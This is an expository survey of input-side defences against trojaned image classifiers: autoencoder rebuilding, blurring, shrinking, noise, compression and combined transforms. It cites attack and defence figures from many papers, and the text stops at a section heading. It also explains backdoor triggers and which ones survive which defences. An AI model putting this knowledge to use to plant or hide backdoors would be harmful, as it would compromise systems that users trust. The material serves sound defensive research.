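# Input-side defences against trojans in pre-trained neural networks: pre-processing, anomaly detection and prediction-distribution checks

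## Trojaned networks and what a defender can do at the input

A trojaned neural network is a trained network with hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. It works as its supplier promised on ordinary inputs. When an input contains the trigger, a particular pattern or alteration, the network outputs the target label, which the attacker chose in advance. Researchers use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably. Most of their work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, but trojans also exist in speech and text networks. Input-side defences change the inputs, screen them, or examine the network's predictions, without altering its weights (the numbers learned in training).

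### How a trojan reaches its user

People accept networks from strangers because training one is expensive. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) noted in *BadNets* that the price of renting one 16-processor Amazon machine reached its maximum of $144 an hour two days before a big conference deadline. They worried about users who avoid that expense by sending data to a hired trainer and getting weights back, or by downloading a finished network from a public repository and adapting it to a new task. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, considered purchased networks, such as a face-recognition module for a door that the vendor could train to mistake a spy's face for an employee's. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, add the poisoned dataset, where users train the network themselves and the trojan comes in with the data. Those users can at least clean the data,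 which someone who receives a finished network cannot do. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker who supplies a finished network has controlled everything except what happens to an input before it reaches the network.

The Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of pre-trained networks in 2017, offered little protection when Gu and colleagues examined it. It listed 39 models, and 22 linked entries had no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a downloader confirm that a file is the one its author posted. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this. Even a matching checksum would not have shown that a model was safe, since a malicious uploader can publish a valid checksum for a trojaned file. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, name Hugging Face as a current repository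 where an attacker can do the same.

Adapting a downloaded network to a new task does not reliably remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues trojaned a classifier of American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those carrying the original trigger. The trigger had little effect on a Swedish network built from an untrojaned American one, which scored 72.7% without it and 70.2% with it.

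Ordinary testing doesn't catch a well-made trojan. A buyer accepts the network if it is accurate enough on held-out pictures, but those pictures are all clean, and the trojan barely lowers accuracy on them. In handwritten-digit networks whose trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, Gu and colleagues measured a clean error at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the trojan, and sometimes slightly below it. A tester has practically no chance of finding the trigger by luck, since a colour patch only three pixels by three has about 10^65 possible fillings, even if its position is known. One strange answer during testing proves nothing either, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, everyone expects a neural network to make occasional mistakes, and the buyer has no trustworthy copy to compare the network with.

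### The definition

Let f be the classifier, x a clean input and y its correct label. Let G be the operation that adds the trigger. The network is trojaned with target label t if, for clean inputs x,

f(x) = y  and  f(G(x)) = t.

Real trojans usually satisfy both equations, but not always, so the field needs the success rates defined below. The target may also depend on the true label y, and Nguyen and Tran (2021) write it as c(y) in *WaNet*. In an "all-to-one" attack, c(y) is the same label for every y. In an "all-to-all" attack, c(y) = y + 1, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. A defender who looks for one suspiciously common predicted label may miss an all-to-all trojan, because it need not produce one.

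### Triggers

Attacks differ mostly in G. The plainest trigger is a small patch: picture a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note near its foot. Here G overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest,

G(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p,

where p is the pattern and the mask m equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The networks that Gu and colleagues built this way read more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

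A trigger can also cover the whole picture faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, laid a Hello Kitty cartoon over photographs of faces, like a ghost image on an old television. Their formula is

G(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where k is the cartoon and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it shows. A small α makes the overlay hard to see, and a larger one makes the attack succeed more often. Every pixel shifts a little, so a defender who hopes to find the trigger and cover it up has no spot to cover. This attack goes by the name Blended.

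WaNet moves a picture's existing pixels along a fixed, smooth field of small displacements, like a photograph printed on cloth that has been pulled slightly out of shape, and adds nothing to the picture. Nguyen and Tran tested it on datasets including CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. The network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and gave the target label to 99.55% of warped ones. It still classified 93.55% of images correctly under other, random warps, so the trigger is this particular warp rather than warping in general. People asked to tell altered pictures from genuine ones misjudged 28.0% of the images in the WaNet trial, compared with 7.4% for patches and 5.7% for blended overlays.

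BadNets, Blended and WaNet are the usual test cases. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers test against the first two most often, and they included WaNet among the five attacks in their own experiments. Each of the three uses the same trigger on every image (a patch, a cartoon and a warp, respectively), which makes the defender's task easier in that respect. Good results against them are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against triggers that vary.

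Some triggers are input-specific, meaning that each pattern is meant to work only on the image it was made for. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used a second network to generate a separate pattern for each image. For example, a coloured squiggle might make the trojaned network classify one photograph of a dog as a plane but have no effect when pasted onto a photograph of a ship. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 99.32% of images that carried their own pattern. When images carried a pattern made for another image, the network still classified 88.16% of them correctly, compared with 94.65% of clean images. Several early defences cut a suspicious region out of one input and pasted it into others to see whether the predictions changed. An input-specific trigger mostly leaves those predictions unchanged, so these defences fail to detect the trojan.

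A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present, but still correctly identifies anyone else who shows the same trigger. One of the paper's networks assigned the target label to 97% of source-class images with the trigger, but to only 12.1% of images from other classes with it. Many defences assume that a trigger determines the output regardless of what else is in the image. That assumption fails here because the trigger's effect also depends on the image's class.

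In the extreme case, a trojan's key is one chosen input with no separable pattern, so a defender cannot strip the trigger from the input. Chen and colleagues tried this with a single photograph as the key, along with the slight variations of it that different cameras might produce. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *PoTrojan*, built trojans that fired on one selected picture and on none of 1,000 others.

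### Four aims

The literature often runs together four things that a defender might want to do about all this.

One input-side defence is to neutralise the trigger. The defender changes every input before it reaches the network, without checking for a trigger, hoping to break any trigger and leave the rest of the input intact. This is called pre-processing, and blurring is a simple example. Rebuilding the input with a second, generative model is usually called purification. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) classes such methods as "bypassing" the trojan. The term fits because the trojan remains in the network and becomes active again if the pre-processing is switched off. The user gets an answer for every input but isn't alerted to attacks.

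Input anomaly detection checks each input and rejects it if it looks suspicious. Unlike pre-processing, this alerts the user to a possible attack, but the user gets no answer for a rejected input, and some rejected inputs will be harmless.

A defender may instead want to know whether the network itself is trojaned. A prediction-distribution check runs many inputs through the network and tests whether its predictions favour one label abnormally often. If they do, the defender has good reason to reject the network, but the check doesn't identify which future inputs to distrust.

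Authors use "detection" both for flagging inputs that contain a trigger and for deciding whether a network is trojaned. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, separate detection from mitigation and use "detection" in the second sense. A 95% detection score could therefore mean that a method caught 95 of 100 triggered pictures or 95 of 100 trojaned networks, and the two figures are not comparable.

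The remaining aim is to remove the trojan, which means changing the weights. Retraining trains the network further on clean data so that the trojan fades. Pruning deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, because a trojan often resides in them. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that neither method was sufficient alone against a sophisticated attacker, so they combined the two.

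### What the defender has to work with

Which of these aims is realistic depends on the defender's access to the model. A firm that uses somebody else's face-recognition service has black-box access. It can send inputs and read outputs, but it cannot see or change the weights, so it cannot retrain or prune the model. Li and colleagues observe that users of a third-party model can still add their own processing step in front of it. The firm could therefore blur or rebuild every photograph before sending it. A firm that holds the weights file has more options. Its access is white-box if it also knows the training data and procedure, and grey-box if it knows only part of that information. It can record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next, and look for inputs that produce unusual ones.

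The checks a defender can run also depend on the form of the output. Some services return a probability for every label, say 0.93 for "stop sign" and 0.05 for "speed limit", while others return only the most probable label. A detector that measures small shifts in confidence needs the probabilities, but one that counts how often each label comes up can work from the labels alone.

Abad and colleagues describe access to a trusted set of clean examples, kept apart from training, as a standard assumption in the field. A purifier trained from scratch needs clean images to learn what ordinary inputs look like, and a detector needs them to set its alarm threshold, but neither needs labels. Labels become necessary when the defender wants to measure how much accuracy a defence such as blurring loses. Blurring can run without any data, but the defender then has to guess the right strength. The clean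 examples should resemble the inputs that the network will meet in use. A threshold tuned on sharp studio portraits may well raise frequent false alarms on images from a camera at a badly lit door.

### The measures

Suppose a defender has 1,000 clean photographs, none of which belongs to the target class, and a copy of each with the trigger added. The undefended network labels 940 of the clean photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. It gives the target label to 980 of the triggered copies, an attack success rate of 98%. With a filter in front of it, the network labels 910 clean photographs correctly and gives the target label to 120 triggered copies, so clean accuracy falls to 91% and the attack success rate to 12%. If the defender instead uses a detector that flags 920 triggered copies and 50 clean photographs, its detection rate is 92% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

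It is worth checking whether a published attack success rate excludes images that truly belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages over the whole test set. With ten classes of equal size, a trojan-free network that classified every image correctly would score 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. A success rate of 10% after a defence may therefore mean that the trojan no longer works at all.

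Attack success rate means little without clean accuracy, because a filter that turned every picture uniformly grey would defeat any trigger but also make the classifier useless. Abad and colleagues found that roughly 65% of defences published at AI conferences report attack success rate, but only about 48% report clean accuracy. For defences published at security conferences, the figures are roughly 80% and 39%.

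Detectors usually give each input a score and flag it as suspicious if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more triggers but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three of the triggered copies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean photographs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered copy scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC also covers thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all clean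 inputs, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 1%.

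## The first experiment: rejecting or rebuilding handwritten digits

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues tested three defences for bought networks on handwritten digits: rejecting suspicious inputs, rebuilding every input with a second network, and retraining the trojaned network. Li and colleagues call the rebuilding method the first pre-processing defence against backdoors. However, the triggers were unlike those in most later work, and some of the headline figures are slightly misleading.

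### Ten networks and a printed 4

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 300 neurons and ten outputs (one per digit). The digit with the highest output was the predicted label.

The triggers were pictures of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. The researchers mixed 864 of these into the training images, about 1.4% of the total, and labelled them all with the target label. They kept another 152 for testing. They trained ten trojaned networks this way, with target labels from 0 to 9, and an eleventh network without a trojan. The trojaned networks had an average attack success rate of 99.2% and an average clean accuracy of 97.77%, compared with 97.97% clean accuracy for the trojan-free network.

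The trigger here is the whole picture, so there is no operation G that adds something to a clean image. Instead, Liu and colleagues describe legitimate inputs as coming from the distribution the buyer expects (handwriting) and triggers as coming from another (print). They argue that an attacker needs this separation, because triggers drawn from the buyer's distribution would turn up in the buyer's tests and lower the measured accuracy. The defender has never seen a trigger but has plenty of legitimate inputs, and all three defences start from those.

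### Rejecting what no class accepts

The defender has no triggers to train a detector on, so Liu and colleagues trained ten binary classifiers on the handwritten digits alone. The first learned to accept 0s and reject every other digit, the second to accept only 1s, and so on. Each new input goes through all ten. If any classifier accepts the input, it passes to the network, and if all ten reject it, the detector rejects it. A genuine digit must belong to one of the ten classes, so one classifier should accept it.

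This method needs labelled digits but does not use the suspect network, so it works with black-box access and flags the same inputs whatever trojan the network contains.

The researchers built two versions of the detector. One used decision trees, which reach a yes or no through a series of simple tests, such as whether a given pixel is brighter than some value. The other used support vector machines, which look for a boundary that separates the two groups of training examples. The researchers tested both on 10,000 handwritten digits and 1,016 printed 4s, which served as the triggers. The trees detected 99.8% of the triggers, missing about two, and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the handwritten digits. The support vector machines detected 72.6% of the triggers, missing about 278, and wrongly flagged 13.4% of the digits. Liu and colleagues recommend the trees where a triggered trojan would do serious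 harm and a moderate number of false alarms is acceptable, although the trees would reject about 1,220 of the 10,000 genuine digits.

It is odd that the trees did so well, because one of the ten was trained to accept 4s and still rejected almost every printed one. The paper doesn't explain why. None of the classifiers measures how unfamiliar a picture is. Each was trained only to separate one digit from the other nine, and that training doesn't determine whether it will accept or reject an unfamiliar picture. Nearly all the printed 4s were rejected by all ten trees, but more than a quarter were accepted by at least one support vector machine trained on the same digits. The 99.8% figure therefore applies only to decision trees and printed 4s, and could be very different for other unfamiliar pictures.

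A small mark on an ordinary digit would almost certainly defeat this detector. Gu and colleagues, for example, used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as a trigger. A decision tree can only learn to test pixels that vary among its training images, and the extreme corners of MNIST images are practically always black, so the trees would give the same output for a handwritten 7 with or without the trigger. The detection rate would then equal the false-positive rate, about 12%, which is no better than rejecting inputs at random.

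### Rebuilding every digit

For buyers who have no labels and cannot alter the network, Liu and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of it. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Theirs had 784 inputs, 784 outputs and three hidden layers that formed a bottleneck. They trained it on the 60,000 handwritten digits, without labels, to minimise the reconstruction error

E = (1/2n) Σ ‖A(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²,

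where A is the autoencoder, xᵢ is the i-th training picture and n is the number of pictures. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, so each term adds up the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If black is 0 and white is 1, a copy that is wrong by 0.1 at every pixel contributes 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 to the sum.

The bottleneck holds fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, so the autoencoder cannot pass the picture through unchanged. Training pushes it to store what handwritten digits have in common, which is enough to copy another handwritten digit closely. A printed 4 has features that handwriting lacks, and the bottleneck captures them poorly, so the copy comes out distorted. Some of the rebuilt 4s were so garbled that a person could not tell which digit they showed. The trojaned network receives only the copy, which the defender hopes no longer resembles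 the pictures that planted the trojan.

With the autoencoder in place, the average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 9.8%, which the researchers describe as disabling 90.2% of the triggers. The remaining 9.8% is about the rate expected if all ten trojans were completely inactive. Suppose all ten trojaned networks label a garbled 4 as a 9, as a trojan-free network would. That counts as a success for the network whose target label is 9 and as a failure for the other nine networks. The same holds for any other label, so every picture yields one success in ten and the average is exactly 10%.

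The trojaned networks behind the autoencoder gave the same label as the trojan-free network on 96.8% of trigger inputs. The trojan can have changed the label on at most the remaining 3.2%, so the 90.2% figure understates how well the defence works.

One of the ten networks hardly counts as trojaned, because its target label was 4 and its "attack" consisted of reading a printed 4 correctly. Including it makes little difference to the success rate without a defence, since the other nine must still have averaged at least 99.1%, but it matters more to the 9.8% success rate after rebuilding. If that network still read half of the rebuilt 4s as 4s, for example, those correct answers would account for about half of the 9.8%, and the nine real attacks would succeed only 5.3% of the time. The paper gives only averages, so the true split is unknown.

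The 1,016 test triggers appear to include the 864 used to train the trojaned networks, since the total is exactly those 864 plus the 152 held back. This overlap shouldn't inflate the defences' results, because neither the detector nor the autoencoder had trained on any printed 4. It may have made the autoencoder's test slightly harder, if the trojaned networks responded more reliably to the pictures they had trained on.

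Rebuilding the digits lowered the trojan-free network's clean accuracy by 1.00 percentage point, to 96.97%, and the trojaned networks' by an average of 2.36 points, to 95.41%. Liu and colleagues don't say why the trojaned networks lost more. Perhaps rebuilding smooths the handwriting and makes some digits look more like print, so that a few harmless inputs set off the trojan, but they didn't test this.

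### Retraining for comparison

The researchers also retrained each network on 12,000 clean, labelled digits, a fifth of the original training set, after which the average attack success rate was 5.9%. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points, including in the trojan-free network, possibly because the smaller set represented handwriting less well. This loss of accuracy was close to that from the autoencoder, but retraining required labels and permission to change the weights.

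Retraining on handwriting made the network with target label 4 worse at recognising print, which lowered the reported attack success rate without improving security. The rate of 5.9% after retraining, against 9.8%, therefore does not show that retraining removed more of the trojan. Ten inactive trojans would score 10%, well above 5.9%, so the retrained networks cannot all have been behaving like one trojan-free network. The ten success rates add up to 59%, so the network with target label 4 labelled at most 59% of printed 4s as 4s after retraining. Before retraining, it must have labelled at least 92% of them as 4s, because the average success rate was 99.2%.

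Later work also shows that the effectiveness of retraining depends heavily on the trigger. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of a BadNets patch from 95.0% to 1.5%, but that of a Blended overlay only from 99.9% to 96.1%.

### When the trigger sits on an ordinary picture

A printed 4 is easy for an autoencoder trained on handwriting to defend against, because the whole picture differs from its training data. Most later attacks alter an ordinary picture, so the autoencoder has to remove the alteration and preserve everything else.

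Rebuilding an image with an autoencoder can disable some triggers. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 photographs. With one type of network, attack success fell from 100% to 2.1% for a three-by-three-pixel patch and to 1.7% for a Blended overlay. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that the trigger is lost because the copy is imperfect and an autoencoder trained on clean data is not very sensitive to the trigger. For these two triggers, the 2017 study's central claim holds that a defender with black-box access and some unlabelled clean images can stop a trojan from firing.

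Rebuilding inputs lowers clean accuracy more on photographs, which have more detail to lose than digits. In the patch experiment, clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.4%, more than twice the average loss on MNIST. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) also reports that an autoencoder performed worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST against triggers that vary. Later defences rebuild inputs with stronger generative models, such as the masked autoencoder in *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

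A trigger that resembles ordinary picture content is much harder to remove. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) describes trojans that respond to an edited attribute, such as a purple hairstyle on a face. On faces, an autoencoder lowered the attack's success rate only from 80.6% to 68.6%. On ImageNet photographs, where the trigger was an artistic style applied to the whole picture, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 47.2%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 82.5% to 64.7%. The paper attributes the attack's resistance to the fact that autoencoders tend to lose faint additions to a picture, and these triggers are not faint additions.

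In *C^2 Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) went further by leaving the photographs unaltered. Their trojans respond to something that certain pictures already contain, such as a horse. Because these pictures are ordinary inputs, the autoencoder should copy them about as well as any others. On CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred classes, attack success was 96.4% without the autoencoder and 93.9% with it. The CIFAR-10 figure of 98.8% deserves less weight because the trigger concept and the target label both appear to have been "airplane". Correctly classified aeroplanes would therefore have counted as successful attacks, the same flaw as in the 2017 network with target label 4. The paper's CIFAR-10 results for the autoencoder against patches and overlays also match those of Li, Zhai and colleagues to the decimal, despite coming from a different kind of network, so they add no independent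 confirmation.

The remaining assumption is that an autoencoder will at least distort a truly unfamiliar input. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this assumption can fail. If the training data are points on a short stretch of a diagonal line, the simplest autoencoder stores each point's position along the line. It then reproduces any other point on that line perfectly, however far it lies from the training data. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged, can do the same beyond the edge of their training data.

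The 2017 autoencoder used ReLU units in every layer except the middle one, which had sigmoid units. Their output stays between 0 and 1, which rules out the endless diagonal. Failures can still occur closer to the data. Bouman and Heskes found that purely sigmoid networks could also reproduce points in the gap between two familiar groups. They then trained a different autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, and found an image that resembled none of them but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training digit. Whether such images appeared depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and even the stage of training. A defender who has only clean data cannot reliably tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail on future inputs.

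## Blurring, shrinking and other simple changes to the input

Unlike an autoencoder, blurring, shrinking or compressing a picture requires no clean images or training. These defences are based on the assumption that the network learned its trigger as one precise pattern, but learned to recognise objects in many positions and sizes. If so, a mild change to the picture might spoil the trigger and leave the object recognisable.

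Call the change T. The defended classifier returns f(T(x)) instead of f(x). For a clean input x whose correct label y is not the target label t, T should satisfy

f(T(x)) = y  and  f(T(G(x))) ≠ t.

The left-hand condition keeps the classifier useful, and the right-hand one stops the trojan. Ideally, f(T(G(x))) would equal y, since a car that classifies a triggered stop sign as some other wrong sign is still in danger. Both conditions depend on the network as well as the picture, so a person can't reliably tell whether a trigger still works by looking at the transformed picture.

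### What smoothing removes

A 3×3 averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its eight neighbours. Suppose a black picture (value 0) contains one white pixel (value 255). Every 3×3 window that includes the white pixel has a mean of 255/9, or about 28, so the white pixel becomes a dark grey patch.

A white block three pixels wide survives the blur better, with softer edges but a bright centre. The window around its central pixel covers only white pixels, so the centre stays at 255. The window around the middle pixel of a side covers six white pixels and three black ones, which gives 170, and the window around a corner pixel covers four white and five black, which gives 113.

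The blur filter barely changes gradual variations in brightness. If a picture brightens by two levels per pixel from left to right, each pixel's darker neighbours on one side cancel the brighter ones on the other, so the filter changes nothing except at the borders. A wave in brightness that rises and falls once across 32 pixels keeps about 99% of its height.

Smoothing should therefore work well on isolated points and fine texture, partly on small patches, and hardly at all on broad patterns. A larger filter weakens larger patches, but it also blurs the object more.

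*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a trigger at the fine end of this range, a faint grid that alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel. The images were blurred with a 3×3 Gaussian filter, which gives the central pixel more weight than its neighbours, especially when the filter's width, σ, is small. At σ = 0.5 the filter leaves about a third of the grid's contrast, and on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 95.97% of the time. At σ = 1 it leaves about 1%, and attack success fell to nearly zero. On 100 classes of larger ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with the two stronger filters tested.

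The size of the filter also matters. *PASTA* (2026) describes a trojan for vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of square tiles. On CIFAR-10, a 3×3 Gaussian filter left the attack's success rate at 86.72%, while a 5×5 filter cut it to 22.85%. Clean accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. A stronger version of the attack, which used ten trigger locations instead of one, still succeeded 71.77% of the time against the 5×5 filter.

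*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) compared ten simple changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, each followed by a rough attempt to undo it, such as blurring and then sharpening. Halving the picture's size and enlarging it again reduced attack success most on average, and blurring came second. The paper then built a defence around shrinking, using a pre-trained network to enlarge the picture and fill in plausible detail. This step alone cut the success of a BadNets patch from 100% to 4.0% and that of a Blended overlay from 99.9% to 3.8%. Success remained high for two triggers that spread smoothly over the whole picture, at 95.3% for SIG, a faint wave pattern, and 94.4% for LF, which was designed to vary smoothly.

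For such triggers, Miah and Bi remove one band of frequencies at a time, from broad variations to fine detail, and check whether the predicted label changes. Used alone, this cut the success rate of SIG to 3.2% and of LF to 21.1%, but the BadNets patch still succeeded 98.2% of the time. The patch's sharp edges spread it over many frequencies, so removing one band leaves most of it in place.

The filter example is only a rough guide to which triggers survive. WaNet's warp is also smooth, but shrinking and enlarging the image cut its success rate to 6.6%.

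### Moving a fixed trigger

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test of whether networks learn a precise pattern. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, then altered the square at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut success sharply, but brightening them made no difference, so changing the trigger's appearance may not weaken the attack.

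A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can move the whole picture. Li and colleagues tried two ways. Flip mirrors the picture from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels, places it at random in a frame of the original size, and fills the border with black. A 32-pixel picture shrunk by four pixels can sit in 25 positions. A three-pixel-wide patch from the bottom right corner returns to that corner in only one of them, and shrinks to about 2.6 pixels wide in all of them.

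Shrinking the image by four pixels cut the patch's success from 100% to 1.5% in a ResNet-34 network and to 1.6% in a VGG-19 network. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% in the ResNet-34 and from 91.9% to 87.6% in the VGG-19. Shrinking by two pixels left success rates of 14.9% and 22.7%. Flipping the image lowered accuracy by less than one point and cut the patch's success to about 1%, but it failed completely against a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same in a mirror.

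These figures are better than the method deserves, for two reasons. The "Blended" trigger in this study, which ShrinkPad cut to 1.8%, was the same small square at 20% opacity, so the result says nothing about cartoons laid over a whole picture. (The autoencoder's 1.7% against a Blended trigger, from the same group, has the same limitation.)

The training procedure also favoured the defence. Li and colleagues padded and randomly cropped the training pictures, a common way to teach a network to recognise objects in different positions, and then stamped on the trigger. The network therefore saw objects in many positions but the trigger in only one. If an attacker poisons the dataset before the victim randomly crops the pictures, the trigger moves too, and the network may learn to respond to it in several places.

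ShrinkPad did much worse in later tests by Miah and Bi. Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut average attack success from 99.9% to 39.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 69.6%, and the network labelled only 36.0% of triggered pictures correctly. A six-by-six patch still succeeded 49.5% of the time, and the LF attack 96.8%. On German traffic signs, clean accuracy dropped to 8.2%, so the low attack success there (17.3%) is of no use. Differences in training and in the amount of shrinking may explain part of the gap from the original results, but a defender who receives a finished network doesn't choose how it was trained.

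### Noise and compression

Li and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the images given to a ResNet-34 and found that it harmed object recognition far more than it harmed the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale cut clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%, while the trigger patch still worked every time. Random shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also did little to stop the attack, and its success rate never fell below 92.6%. The researchers therefore recommend changes that move the trigger rather than changes that only recolour it.

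One way to limit the loss of accuracy is to make many noisy copies of an input and average the network's predictions,

F(x) = (1/n) Σ p(x + εᵢ),

where p gives the probability of each label, εᵢ is the noise added to the i-th copy and n is the number of copies. The classifier returns the label with the highest average. Errors that differ from copy to copy tend to cancel out. Some versions of this method come with a mathematical proof, but here the question is only whether it stops trojans in practice.

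Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input mostly fails to stop trojans. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this defence in *TrojanZoo*, a common test platform for attacks and defences, against eight attacks with ten trojaned networks each. It lowered the success of seven attacks by at most 0.5 percentage points. It lowered the eighth by 89.1 points, but that attack used a separate module added to the network, which had to recognise its trigger almost exactly. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which suggests that the noise was mild, but the experiment by Li and colleagues gives little reason to expect more from stronger noise. If the trigger works in nearly every noisy copy, the averaged prediction is still the target label.

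Pang and colleagues also tested shrinking and enlarging the image. This lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 4.9 points and lowered attack success by 5.4 points or less for six of the eight attacks, including only 2.2 points for BadNets. In Miah and Bi's test, the same operation reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch to 4.0%. The two groups used different trojans and different ways of enlarging the image, so a good result for one version of rescaling does not carry over to another. In the TrojanZoo comparison, an autoencoder did better than either simple method, lowering attack success by 4.6 to 87.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

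Compression is an attractive defence because many systems already compress the pictures they receive. JPEG describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less exactly, or drops them. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, argue that many invisible triggers depend on this fine detail. When they removed the high frequencies from triggered test pictures, attack success dropped substantially. However, they mainly study compression that damages a poisoned dataset before training, rather than a defender compressing inputs to a trained network.

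How well these changes work at test time depends on the trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports signs that a trigger for one trojaned image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use, stopped activating under heavy JPEG compression (quality 20). *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested trojaned robot-control networks whose trigger was an object in the scene. Attack success stayed at 87% or more after the same compression or added noise. When the trigger was absent, the robots still completed about 91% to 95% of their tasks, so the changes were mild enough to use but didn't stop the attack.

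### Searching for a combination

Several changes together might work where one fails. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched 71 image operations for a good combination. They tested each on three trojaned networks, using 200 clean and 200 triggered pictures per network, and discarded any that reduced accuracy on clean pictures to below 70%. From the rest they kept the six with the lowest average attack success. These were three kinds of median filter (which replaces a pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood), a lens-like distortion, a random shrink-and-pad similar to ShrinkPad, and a random mixture of shifting, rotating and scaling.

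The best single operation, the random mixture, lowered average attack success only from 98.8% to 58.3%. Using all six together worked better but ruined the classifier's accuracy, so Qiu and colleagues briefly retrained the network on 10,000 clean pictures that had gone through the six operations, so that it could handle distorted inputs. In use, each new picture goes through only three of the operations.

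The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent, for the three trojans used in the search.

| Defence | Faint pattern over CIFAR-10 pictures | Corner pattern on CIFAR-10 pictures | Watermark over faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six operations on the input only | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
| Retraining only | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
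| Retraining, then three operations on the input | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Retraining accounted for most of the drop in attack success on these three trojans. The input changes mattered more against an attack that was not used in the search, a square trigger on faces. That attack still succeeded 100% of the time after retraining alone, but only 1.5% of the time with the full method. Across all eight attacks in the study, the full method reduced average attack success from 95.4% to 5.3% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%.

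A defender with black-box access can use only ShrinkPad, the table's second row, because it does not modify the network. In the same study, attacks succeeded against ShrinkPad 50.2% of the time on average. Square patches succeeded only 1.5% to 13.0% of the time, but the watermark succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on both faces and CIFAR-10. The table's corner pattern, which was designed by an optimisation procedure, succeeded 98.5% of the time even though it is a local trigger, so a trigger's shape and position do not determine whether moving it will help.

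### Triggers trained to survive

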